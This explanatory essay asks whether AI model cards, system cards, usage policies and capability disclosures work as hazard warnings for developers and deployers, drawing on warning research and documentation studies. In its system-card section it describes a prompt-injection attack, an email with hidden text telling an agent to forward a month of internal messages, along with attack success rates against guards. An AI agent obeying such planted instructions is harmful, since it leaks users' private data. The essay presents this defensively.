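# Do written hazard warnings change how developers and deployers use AI systems?

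## What is a hazard warning in AI, and how is it supposed to work?

A hazard warning is a text written to inform people of a danger so that they act differently. Psychologists have studied the warnings on medicine bottles, ladders and pesticide drums for decades. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models now publish warnings too, mostly inside longer documents. These warnings most need to reach the programmers and organisations that put the models to use.

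*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences of exposure to it, and directions for avoiding it. The list is useful for assessing AI documents as warnings, though none of them look much like a label.

### Four kinds of text

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model, covering its uses, performance and limits. Researchers proposed the format in 2019, and it spread after Hugging Face, a website where people share models, adopted it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards, including the one for Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT). A card's natural reader is an engineer choosing between models. An engineer who needs transcripts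 for a hospital could look up a model's weak spots, then test it on the hospital's own recordings or choose another model.

A system card is a long report that comes out with a major model release and covers capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. A passage on page 81 describes prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides an instruction inside material that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) will read. Anthropic's example is an email with hidden text ordering the agent to forward a month of internal messages. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is vulnerable. The passage describes the hazard and its consequence, then moves on to attack success rates and the defences in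 Anthropic's own products, without giving directions for outside developers. They have to work out a remedy themselves, such as letting the agent read the inbox but not send anything.

A usage policy sets out what a provider's customers may and may not do with a model. Anthropic's prohibits some uses, such as writing malware and building software to monitor people without their consent, and sets requirements for high-risk uses. Compliance staff may be more likely than engineers to read it, but whoever runs the project decides whether to build the product at all and what extra checks to add.

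A capability disclosure is a public statement that a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic (2026) published one jointly with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, and they urged everyone to follow the steps the National Security Agency had laid out for moving to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics. The directions are the clearest part of this disclosure, and they apply to anyone who runs a system that depends on the older methods, even if they don't use AI. System cards can also contain disclosures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected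 systems, with no person guiding each step.

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), a paper on why people fail at computer-security tasks, Cranor defines warnings as messages that alert people to act immediately against a hazard. She distinguishes them from notices, which describe something and leave the judgement to the reader, and from policies, which set rules, though one text can do two of these jobs. By these definitions, much of the AI text discussed here is not strictly warning, and a system card is a notice with warnings scattered through it. Cranor also places security messages on a scale from active to passive. An active message interrupts the task, as when the Firefox browser refuses to load a suspected fraud site until the user overrides it. A passive message is easy to ignore. All four kinds of AI text are at the passive end, because a developer can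 build on a model without opening any of them.

### Who is supposed to act

A provider is the company or group that trains and releases a model. A downstream developer builds a product on someone else's model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. If a small firm builds an email assistant on Claude and sells it to a law practice, Anthropic is the provider, the small firm is the downstream developer, and the law practice is the deployer. Anthropic can retrain the model or put filters around it. The small firm chooses which tools the assistant gets. The law practice chooses which mailboxes to connect and whether staff must approve outgoing messages, but it may never have heard of Claude's system card because it bought the assistant from the small firm.

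The same organisation or person can hold several of these roles. Anthropic builds products on its own models, and Puhlfürß and colleagues describe engineers on Hugging Face and GitHub who both supply models and use other people's, so they write model cards as well as read them.

Safety researchers have long worked with a chain like this. Wogalter and colleagues describe safety information passing from manufacturer to distributor, employer and end user, while feedback returns the other way. The parallel with AI is imperfect because employers seldom rebuild the machines they buy, whereas downstream developers routinely change what a model can access and so can create hazards the provider never tested for.

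### From source to behaviour

The standard account of how a warning works is the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s. In this model, a message passes from a source through a channel to a receiver. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), list the steps inside the receiver: switching attention to the warning, keeping it there, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and finally behaviour. The receiver's traits and surroundings affect every step.

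For the firm with the email assistant, the source of the warning is Anthropic. The firm's opinion of Anthropic matters because people's view of who issued a warning affects how they rate the hazard and how believable they find the warning. A provider is an awkward source because it knows the model better than anyone but also sells it. The channel is a PDF on a website, far from the code editor where someone will decide what the assistant may do. That distance is also a handicap, since warnings are most effective close to the hazard in time and space, according to Wogalter and colleagues.

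Attention requires a developer to notice that the system card exists and then read as far as page 81. Comprehension means understanding what prompt injection is, and memory means recalling it when the team sets the assistant's permissions, perhaps weeks later. Cranor distinguishes a further ability, knowledge transfer, which is recognising that the message applies to a situation. Readers of a system card need this ability, though people may not need it when software detects a hazard and shows the warning automatically.

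At the beliefs stage, the team decides whether the danger is real and applies to them. Cranor writes that experts may follow complicated instructions better than novices, but may also second-guess a warning and wrongly conclude that the risk is small. The next stage is motivation. Someone has to want the safety more than the feature, even though an assistant that cannot send email is a worse product. The last stage is behaviour, when a developer removes the assistant's permission to send email or adds an approval step. Compliance means doing what the writer of the warning recommends, so people can notice, understand and believe a warning without complying.

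Each stage depends on the one before it, so a failure at one can stop the rest. A developer who never opens a page can't understand, believe or follow the warning on it. But C-HIP is more of a checklist than a description of how people think. Cranor, who adapted it to computer security, cautions that people may skip some steps of her version and repeat others. A developer may hear about prompt injection from a colleague and remove the permission without ever opening the card.

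### Eighteen teams out of a thousand

Multiplying the shares of readers who get through each stage shows roughly how fast readers drop out. The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose 1,000 teams build on a model whose card contains a warning that matters to all of them.

| Stage | Share of remaining teams that get through (invented) | Teams left | Final count if every team got through this stage |
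|---|---|---|---|
| Open the card | 30% | 300 | 60 |
| Reach the risk section | 50% | 150 | 36 |
| Understand it | 60% | 90 | 30 |
| Think it applies to them | 50% | 45 | 36 |
| Act on it | 40% | 18 | 45 |

Only 18 of the 1,000 teams act (1.8%), although no single row looks disastrous. As the last column shows, perfectly clear prose would bring the total to 30, and getting every team to open the card would bring it to 60, which is still only 6%. Improving one stage alone would therefore leave most teams not acting on the warning. Even these gains assume that the shares at the other stages stay the same, which they probably would not. The 300 teams that open the card unprompted are presumably the careful ones, and the other 700 might just skim it.

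We can roughly check the invented shares against published figures. In Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022), eight people ranked the sections of a model card by the order in which they look at them, and the section on bias, risks and limitations came second. That is mildly encouraging for the second row, though eight people's survey answers may not reflect how a team behaves under a deadline. For understanding, the American standard for safety symbols requires at least 85% comprehension and the international standard 67%, so the invented 60% would fail both.

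Some teams, however, leave such decisions to a hosting platform. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 teams use the same platform, and one person there reads the card and changes the default so that no assistant can send email without approval. That protects all 400 teams, including those that have never heard of prompt injection. With about 11 protected teams among the other 600, the total rises from 18 to about 411.

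But if the platform's reviewer is no more diligent than an average team, the chance that they act is 1.8%, and the expected number of teams is still 18. The actual number would nearly always be 11 and occasionally 411. If the reviewer instead has an even chance of acting, which seems modest for someone whose job is to read such documents, the expected number rises to 211. A survey showing that few developers read model cards would therefore reveal little about safety unless it also showed who those few are and how many products depend on them.

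### Why safety engineers warn last

Safety engineers rank the ways of controlling a hazard in what they call the hierarchy of hazard control. Laughery and Wogalter's *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* sets it out for consumer products. Manufacturers should design the hazard out if possible, guard against it if not, and warn people if they can do neither. If a manufacturer replaces the flammable propellant in hair spray with one that does not burn, no fire warning is needed. A guard keeps people and the hazard apart with a barrier or a procedure. For example, a punch press may run only when the operator presses two switches, one with each hand, and a medicine may be available only on prescription. Warnings rank last because they are less reliable. People may not see them, may not understand them, or may understand them and carry on anyway.

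Removing the hazard of prompt injection would mean building an assistant that cannot both read private mail and act on it. Anthropic's blocking classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and stop them, are guards, and its restriction of Mythos 5.1 to vetted users resembles requiring a prescription for a drug. Guards can prevent many attacks without anyone reading a warning. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in a web browser against hidden instructions, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without its guards against prompt injection and in none with them. The guards were less effective in a coding test where the attacker was a program that its makers had tuned on the same scenarios used in the test. They cut the success rate from about 57% to about 13%, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes these guards as features of its own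 products, so a firm building its own assistant cannot assume it will have them and may have only the warning to rely on.

Usage policies belong with warnings at the bottom of the hierarchy, at least where the provider does not enforce them with software. Laughery and Wogalter treat training and workplace rules as similar to warnings because they also depend on influencing what people do.

Warnings are still useful alongside other protections, and a fence around a power station should still have a sign on it. Laughery and Wogalter object to using a warning in place of a better design. For example, the manual for a turkey fryer that tips over easily tells owners to keep children and pets away from the hot oil, when a fourth leg would probably do more to protect them. Their harder case is a car seat that reclines almost flat, so that the shoulder belt no longer touches the passenger's chest.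 Manufacturers could limit the angle, but they believe customers want the feature, so they put a warning in the owner's manual instead, and most people remain unaware of the hazard. An agent that reads mail and acts on it unsupervised looks a lot like the reclining seat, because the dangerous feature is what people are paying for.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence on whether warnings work comes from three groups, and it should not all count equally. The most direct evidence comes from AI developers and deployers handling real AI documents, but there is little of it. Evidence from other professionals who receive warnings at work, such as doctors, software engineers and factory workers, should count for less. Evidence from consumers is the weakest, though much of the classic research is about them.

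Professionals rank above consumers because their situation is closer to a developer's. They have training, answer to an employer, and get fuller documents. According to *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, workers have access to both labels and safety data sheets for chemicals, while consumers generally have only the labels. A safety data sheet is a fair counterpart to a system card. Findings about consumers could understate or overstate the effect of warnings on developers, who should understand a technical warning better but may also be quicker to explain it away. Findings about noticing probably carry over better than findings about motivation, because developers notice things much as other people do but have unusual incentives.

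Within each grade, a lot depends on what the researchers measured. Wogalter and colleagues consider compliance in real settings the ideal measure, but such studies are expensive and can put people at risk, so researchers often settle for what people remember or say they would do. In the invented example, only 18 teams took any action, but a comprehension test would have counted 90 as successes, and a question about whether the warning applied to them would have counted 45.

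## Do warnings change behaviour in the fields that have measured them?

In studies of consumers, warnings change behaviour modestly on average, though the effect varies a lot with the product and the requested behaviour. Some researchers have doubted even this modest effect, and a few of their doubts remain unresolved.

### The averages

*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 15 studies, with 79 experimental conditions and control groups, into one estimate. Warnings increased safe behaviour among both students and other people. But compliance varied considerably, and in a few of the studies the warning backfired, as Andrews (2011) notes in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration.

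In a 2004 meta-analysis of more than 44 studies, Argo and Main looked for conditions that make a warning label work better or worse. They examined attention, comprehension, risk perception and compliance separately, and found such conditions for all but comprehension.

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues, 2017) is the largest of these meta-analyses, with 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. The effect size is the correlation r, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 when a warning makes no difference. The analysis separates labels meant to get people to stop or cut down, such as cigarette warnings, from labels meant to get people to use a product safely.

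| Stage | r, labels asking people to stop or cut down | r, labels asking for safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Each r can be converted to percentages by assuming that the warned and unwarned groups are the same size and that half of all the people comply. Compliance is then 50% plus half of r in the warned group and 50% minus half of r in the unwarned group. An r of 0.32 means that about 66% of the warned group comply, against 34% of the unwarned group, and an r of 0.10 means 55% against 45%. For the table's behaviour row, this gives 59% against 41% for labels meant to get people to stop or cut down, and 69.5% against 30.5% for labels meant to promote safe use.

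If the overall share who comply is p rather than 50%, the gap between the groups is 2r√(p(1−p)). Few teams may take a given precaution unprompted, so a low p is more realistic for AI. With p at 10%, an r of 0.18 gives a gap of about 11 percentage points, with roughly 15% complying when warned and 5% when not. This gap is smaller than at 50%, but the warning roughly triples the share who comply.

For labels that ask people to stop or cut down, the effect shrinks from comprehension onwards, as expected under the C-HIP model. For example, smokers' knowledge is easier to change than their smoking. In the safe-use column, however, the effect on behaviour is larger than the effect on any stage that is supposed to precede it. Perhaps people can follow an instruction such as "wear gloves" without changing their opinion of the danger, which would fit Cranor's caution that people sometimes skip steps.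 Another possible explanation is that different studies measured different stages, so the column does not follow one group of people throughout. For the same reason, these correlations cannot be multiplied together like the invented shares in the 1,000-team example.

There are good reasons to expect system cards and prohibitions in usage policies to change behaviour less than the table implies. Taken at face value, the table implies quite a large effect for system cards, because the action they call for, if any, is mostly safe use, such as adding an approval step before an agent sends email. It implies a smaller effect for a usage policy that prohibits a product, which is closer to a label telling people to stop.

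### What people choose, and what they say they would choose

Studies of soft drink warnings allow a direct comparison of hypothetical and real choices. Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, combined 23 experiments with a total of 16,241 people. They report effects as d, the difference between the warned and control groups' averages in standard deviations. For groups of equal size, r is roughly d/√(d²+4), and this formula converts their results to the scale used in the table above.

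| Outcome | Size of d | Approximate r | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotional reaction | 0.69 | 0.33 | 66% against 34% |
| Thinking about health effects | 0.65 | 0.31 | 65% against 35% |
| Fewer sugary drinks in hypothetical choices | 0.32 | 0.16 | 58% against 42% |
| Fewer sugary drinks bought or consumed | 0.17 | 0.08 | 54% against 46% |

The warnings made people worry and think, but had a much smaller effect on what they bought. The effect on real behaviour was about half the effect on hypothetical choices, although the margins of error overlap. The 95% confidence interval for real behaviour runs from a split of about 51/49 to about 57/43, so the warnings probably do have an effect, but it could be tiny.

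Warning labels on food and alcohol seem to have a larger effect, at least on what people choose. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 randomised trials and combined the results of nine, with 12,635 participants. People were 26% less likely to choose a product that carried a health warning. If 50 out of 100 people would have picked a drink without a label, 37 would pick it with one. Text-only labels reduced selection by 21%. However, many of these choices were hypothetical, and only one of the 14 trials measured how much people ate or drank.

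The evidence on e-cigarette warnings is about attitudes and intentions. Jang, Noar and colleagues pooled 24 studies of text warnings, with 22,549 participants, and found that the warnings made people see vaping as more harmful and more addictive. Warnings about health harms raised intentions to quit more than warnings about addiction did. UNC Hussman's announcement, *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*, describes the warnings as effective in discouraging vaping, a stronger claim than the outcomes it lists support. If the ratio from soft drinks held here, the effect on actual vaping would be about half the effect on intentions, but that is a guess. Noar points out that users throw away the packaging, so someone who borrows a vape at a party may never see the warning. A law practice that buys an email assistant from a small firm may likewise never see a warning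 given to that firm.

Researchers have studied whether the warning labels that millions of people see on cigarettes and alcohol change their behaviour. According to Clarke and colleagues, warnings on cigarette packs reduce smoking, and stronger warnings are associated with more attempts to quit and fewer cigarettes smoked. Some of this evidence is correlational, and governments that strengthen their labels may also raise taxes or restrict advertising around the same time.

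That problem makes the size of the effect hard to measure. A fact sheet from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supports graphic labels, cites an estimate, based on Canada's experience, that the US would have had 5.3 to 8.6 million fewer adult smokers in 2013 if it had introduced such labels in 2012. It also cites a study that predicted a 5% fall in smoking within a few years, which would be about 2 million of the country's roughly 42 million adult smokers at the time. Both figures come from models, and the first is at least two and a half times the second.

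Andrews reports that six months after alcohol warning labels appeared, drinking fell by a small but statistically significant amount among pregnant women who were already light drinkers. Frequent drinkers, who have the most reason to change, know about the labels but find them less believable than other people do.

### The case against warnings

In the 1980s several researchers concluded that warnings hardly worked. McCarthy and colleagues surveyed the literature in 1984 and found no compelling evidence that warning signs change what consumers do. Pepper, a law professor, went further in the 1989 report *Warning Signs* and said there was overwhelming evidence that they are ineffective. Pepper argued that courts favoured warnings because they were cheap and seemed sensible. Manufacturers then neglected other kinds of safety engineering, and the large number of warnings may have made all of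 them less effective.

In the best-known study on this side, Dorris and Purswell (1977) put warnings on hammers and found that people paid no attention to them, however severe the wording. In another study in Pepper's review, Ursic (1984) tested warnings on hair dryers and bug killers. People did not remember the safety information afterwards, but the warnings made them think the products were more effective. AI warnings could have a similar effect, since a statement that a model can find unknown security flaws is also a reason to buy it.

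Later research in neighbouring fields gave the sceptics some support. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that consumers benefit from government-mandated disclaimers in advertisements. *A meta analysis of the efficacy of trigger warnings* (2023) examined notices that tell people they are about to see distressing material. These notices reliably made people more anxious beforehand but had no effect on how they felt about the material. There was no clear evidence that the notices led people to avoid it, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to engage with it. Disclaimers and trigger warnings have different purposes from a label on a solvent, so these results do not refute the meta-analyses of product warnings, but they do show that a warning can make people anxious without leading them to take useful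 action.

In a 1985 experiment, Godfrey, Rothstein and Laughery put warnings on a telephone, a copying machine, a drinking fountain and a door, and office workers changed what they did, though far fewer complied when it was inconvenient. Pepper describes this experiment but still writes that there is no evidence of any effect on behaviour. Cox and colleagues later found that the average effect across controlled studies was positive, so "no evidence" is no longer a fair description of the literature.

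The hammer study is also limited evidence about warnings in general, because everyone knows that a hammer can hurt and people who have used one for years have no reason to read its label. A warning can help more when the danger is hidden or the task is unfamiliar. For instance, Smith found in *On-product Warnings as Reminders* that a label on the product raised compliance when people were installing computer memory. Prompt injection is a hidden danger to someone building their first email assistant, but it may be a familiar one to a security engineer who has built ten.

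Despite these replies, the sceptics could still be right that labels on many products don't reduce accidents. The meta-analyses mostly concern whether people notice, remember and follow warnings. A warning could raise compliance without preventing many injuries, for example if the people who comply were already careful. Andrews encourages researchers to use accident data.

### How far to mark the averages down

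Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that found an effect, probably inflates these averages. Grummon and Hall included only peer-reviewed articles and did not look for unpublished work, which they list as a limitation. Clarke and colleagues searched conference proceedings and a collection of unpublished psychology papers and still found a sizeable effect, so publication bias is unlikely to explain all of the measured effect.

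When labels ask people to stop or cut down, the average published effect on behaviour is r = 0.18. If every published estimate were matched by an unpublished one of equal weight that found no effect, the true average would be 0.09. Lowering the average to 0.02 would take eight such null results for each published estimate. One unpublished null result per published estimate is believable in a field with many small experiments, but eight is much less so.

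Laboratory settings are a bigger problem. Marc Green, a consultant who writes about warnings in court cases, argues in *Caution* that most of this research is weak evidence of how people behave in real life. Subjects know somebody is watching them, and they give up nothing by complying. All 14 trials that Clarke and colleagues reviewed took place online or in a laboratory.

Experimenters also put the label in front of people, whereas developers have to find the system card themselves. Suppose the safe-use figure of 0.39 is right for people who see a warning, so that 69.5% comply instead of 30.5%. If only 30% of teams open the document, as in the invented example, overall compliance rises from 30.5% to about 42%. The gap falls from 39 points to about 12, and r falls from 0.39 to roughly 0.12, solely because the other 70% of teams never see the warning.

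McGrath (2011), in *The Role of Equipment Warning Labels in the Industrial Workplace*, studied a working university shop where students built theatre sets. For about three months, 36 students used a table saw with several warning labels on it. Nobody told them that the labels were being studied. At the end, 23 said they had noticed a label, 12 said they had read one, and 8 said they remembered it. Only 5 could describe any of the content, and what they described was always about losing fingers.

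The students had also received half an hour of face-to-face training, a video and handouts, so they did not depend on the labels. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the training 9.2 for effectiveness and the labels 4.8. None of them was injured on the saw, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the labels helped prevent injuries. McGrath suggests that labels work mainly as reminders of what people have already learned from someone else.

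Self-report was also unreliable in the saw study, where 64% of the students said they had noticed a warning but only 14% could say what it was about. Field experiments can have the same problem. *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information* (Magat, Viscusi and Huber, 1988) reports a field experiment with 957 consumers, but its evidence that well-designed labels help is that people said they intended to take more precautions. The soft-drink results are a reason to cut figures for intended precautions by about half.

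Follow-up is also usually short. In the trials that Clarke and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured the outcome immediately after a single exposure. Andrews warns that a label's effects may be temporary if nothing reinforces it, and people who see the same warning repeatedly tend to stop responding. The average effect of a first exposure is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to a warning they see every week.

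These discounts overlap, so applying them all in full would be wrong. Even so, an r of 0.39 looks far too high for a warning in a document that readers have to seek out. About 0.10 seems a more sensible starting guess, and the true correlation could easily be lower.

### When the reader is paid, expert and under deadline

Consumers who obey a warning usually protect themselves, whereas developers who obey one mostly protect other people. If the email assistant leaks a month of messages, the victims are the law practice and its clients, but the burden of making a safer and less convenient product would have fallen on the small firm that built it. In the consumer research, the pregnant women who cut down on alcohol come closest to acting for someone else's sake, and few developers care that much about a customer's email. However, some developers are paid specifically to keep a product secure,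 and a company can lose contracts and its reputation.

Two studies of safety symbols in Pepper's report suggest how much expertise helps comprehension, though they used different symbols and tests. When Collins tested mine-safety symbols on miners, at least 85% correctly interpreted 34 of the 40 messages. When Easterby and Hakiel tested hazard symbols on about 4,000 consumers, only 20% understood even the best symbols by a strict standard, and 50% by a lax one. Developers who work with AI agents every day are closer in expertise to the miners than to the consumers.

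How expertise affects attention is less clear. Argo and Main found that people pay more attention to warnings on products they know less well, which suggests that experienced developers will skim them. In McGrath's workshop, however, five of the 16 students with more than one semester of experience remembered a label, and none of the 20 newcomers did. McGrath calls the study exploratory, and five people are too few to overturn the earlier finding. Perhaps the experienced students had walked past the label more often.

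A deadline makes it harder to comply with a warning. In the office experiment, people were willing to avoid a particular drinking fountain, but not when the alternative was inconvenient. Removing a feature a week before launch is much more inconvenient than walking to another fountain. However, Andrews reports that Argo and Main found more compliance when precautions were more burdensome. That might be because the most burdensome precautions tend to be for the most serious dangers, but it is hard to see why a team that is running late would become more careful as the work increased.

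Following a warning is in one respect easier for developers than for consumers. A smoker has to keep following the warning on the packet many times a day, for years. A developer who removes an assistant's permission to send email does it once, and the restriction stays until somebody changes the code. Forgetting the warning later matters less for a decision like that, provided the warning reaches the developer before the decision is made.

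## Do developers and deployers read AI documentation, and do they understand it?

Most people who upload models to Hugging Face have not written any warnings for them. The most popular models usually come with some safety text, but it tends to be general. People without training in machine learning may also struggle to work out from a model card what the model does.

### Is there a warning to read?

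*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used a keyword search on the 32,111 model cards that Hugging Face had in October 2022 and found a limitations section in 17.4% of them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues) searched the 461,181 cards that Hugging Face had by July 2024 for a wider set of words, including risk, bias, misuse and safety, and found a matching section in 14%. Of these sections, 96% were exact duplicates.

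Most of the duplicates are unfilled templates. Some software automatically creates a card from Hugging Face's template, with a risk heading and a note that more information is needed. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 52,983 still had the template text, and others only referred the reader to another card. That left 9,668 cards with risk content, or 2.1% of all cards, and only 2,672 of these had content of their own. Some of the remaining copying is reasonable, because a slightly modified model may well have the same hazards as the original.

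A second team, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, counted projects rather than cards in *Responsible AI in the OSS*. They found risk documentation in 2.2% of 456,545 usable projects in June 2024. They screened out template text and counted projects with no card as having no documentation. Their 2.2% comes to about 10,000 projects, close to the 9,668 cards that Rao and colleagues found a month later by another method. The 2.2% is therefore compatible with the 14%, which is a count of headings whether or not anyone had written something under them. The 17.4% from 2022 is also mostly headings. When Rao and colleagues applied their search to the same 2022 cards, 95% of the risk sections were duplicates and only 322 cards had unique text.

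These percentages make the situation look worse than it is for most users, because they count an abandoned student experiment the same as a model with millions of downloads. Individuals had made about 88% of the projects that Chakraborti and colleagues examined, and only about 5% had been used in an application. In the 2022 data, fewer than half of all models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section.

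More recent studies of popular models found higher rates of documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific text, but only 21.2% referred to a usage policy. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports text on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models.

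The evidence is less clear for less-downloaded models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool extracted limitations for 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. But it found a meaningful description for only 211 of the models, which is hard to believe, so it probably misses much of the ordinary prose.

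| Source | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, 2024 | Any risk-related section | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | The same cards | Risk section with real content | 2.1% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 projects, with or without a card, 2024 | Risk documentation, excluding template text | 2.2% |
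| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | Safety-specific text | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Limitations that a tool could extract | 16.7% |

A developer who picks one of the best-known models will therefore probably find something about safety on its card. Within the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords its card contained. The company behind the model mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

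Models with higher test scores may be less likely to come with risk documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 language models on a public leaderboard that ranks models by test results. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds that a model's card documented risks. Fewer than 70 of these models had any risk documentation, so the exact figure is uncertain, but developers who choose from the top of a leaderboard may be choosing from the models with the fewest warnings. In a larger sample of about 7,000 projects, models trained on medical or financial data were no more likely than others to come with risk documentation, although mistakes in those fields can be especially harmful.

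### Disclaimers instead of directions

The typical safety text on a popular card is a disclaimer. In the 2022 data, 89% of the limitations sections on the top 100 cards had one, such as a statement that the model was not intended for production, compared with 12% across all cards with a limitations section. Chae and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 2026, with many safety sections warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone tested it, what went wrong or which kinds of attack make it less safe.

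Such a sentence barely names a hazard and leaves out both the consequences and how to avoid them. The small firm with the email assistant could read it, believe it and still not know whether to remove the assistant's permission to send mail. Cards cover technical details more carefully. In a review of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. The cards often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but rarely discussed them in depth.

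Some model cards do tell readers how to reduce the risks of using a model. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared five cards that earlier researchers had praised with five for models that were trending in early 2025. Four of the praised cards assessed risks, and four recommended ways to reduce them. Two of the trending cards assessed risks, and apparently none recommended any mitigations. Ten cards are too few for a reliable comparison of the two groups.

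Model cards also cover hazards unevenly. Rao and colleagues compared the risks on model cards with a database of real incidents and found that developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incidents. This is understandable, since fraud depends on what other people do with a model, and its developer may be no better at predicting that than anyone else. Respondents to the Hugging Face survey also rated the sections on uses, risks and limitations as the hardest to write. A deployer may therefore get a warning about skewed training data but none that the model could be used for fraud.

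### Who opens the document?

Unlike blank templates, system cards have too much text. Claude Fable 5's card is 319 pages long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer who goes through each major system card as it comes out admitted to skipping parts of this one. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about 40,000 words, which would take nearly three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A team choosing between three models has three cards to read.

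Reading a card once may not be enough, because the developer can revise it after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. One revision corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the original test was set up wrongly. A hospital supplier that read the card only at launch would still be relying on the old scores.

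OpenAI's card opens with a seven-point summary that a developer can read in a few minutes. The company also published the summary separately as *Safety overview* (2026). The points cover the model's abilities, its test results and the protections OpenAI has added, but they include no instructions for outside developers.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Half chose by trial and error, for example by running every candidate on their own test data. Some settled for a model that was good enough, and some gave a lot of weight to price. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards. One had consulted the vendor's technical documentation when choosing a model to analyse video.

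Trial and error is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do a job, and for some hazards it works better than reading the documentation. A team that runs a speech-recognition model on its own recordings will soon notice its trouble with accents. Written warnings are most needed for hazards that stay hidden in normal use, such as prompt injection, which a team will not discover by trying out an assistant because nobody in the trial is attacking it.

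Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), and only six were familiar with model cards. One expert said that some people read all the documentation in advance, while others turn to it only when they run into a problem. The second habit is worse for hazard warnings, because those readers may not see a warning until after the accident it was meant to prevent.

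The risks section ranked second in the eight-person Hugging Face survey, but the rankings closely followed the order in which the questionnaire listed the sections, which weakens this as evidence of interest. When asked an open question about what people want to know about a model, three respondents mentioned its task, two its training data and two how to run it. Bias and limitations also came up, but not as the main concern.

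None of these studies recorded how many people open a card or how far they scroll. Liang and colleagues came closest. They added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads then rose moderately. People may have read the new cards and liked them, or the extra text may have made the models easier to find. In either case, we learn little about whether people read the risk section. The invented figure of 30% of teams opening the card could therefore be too high or too low. For a 300-page system card it is probably too high, at least if opening the card means reaching the relevant page.

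### What readers make of a model card

The clearest evidence on comprehension comes from a second set of interviews by Crisan and colleagues. They recruited 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning. Half programmed at least weekly, and the rest rarely or never did. Each analyst thought aloud while exploring a real model card from Hugging Face. The card described a model with the simple task of judging whether a piece of text is positive or negative.

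Almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into categories but could not say which ones. One mistook the training dataset for the model. Another three answered correctly but were not confident. The confusion arose partly because the model was adapted from an older one, so the information was spread across two model cards.

About 60% therefore got it right, the same as the invented share for comprehension in the 1,000-team example. That share was for understanding a warning, though, and a model's purpose should be much easier to understand than its risks. On the other hand, the analysts were not engineers, and a team that builds AI products for a living should do better. The two groups of analysts responded in broadly similar ways despite their different programming experience.

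Several analysts found the risk information about safety and ethics too abstract to use. One asked how anyone could know which uses were unintended. Another read "bias" as a technical term for how a model fits its data and did not connect it with discrimination. This analyst and the card's author would both have thought the warning was clear. Experts in the first set of interviews also criticized vague warnings, and one called it a cop-out to say that there is some bias somewhere.

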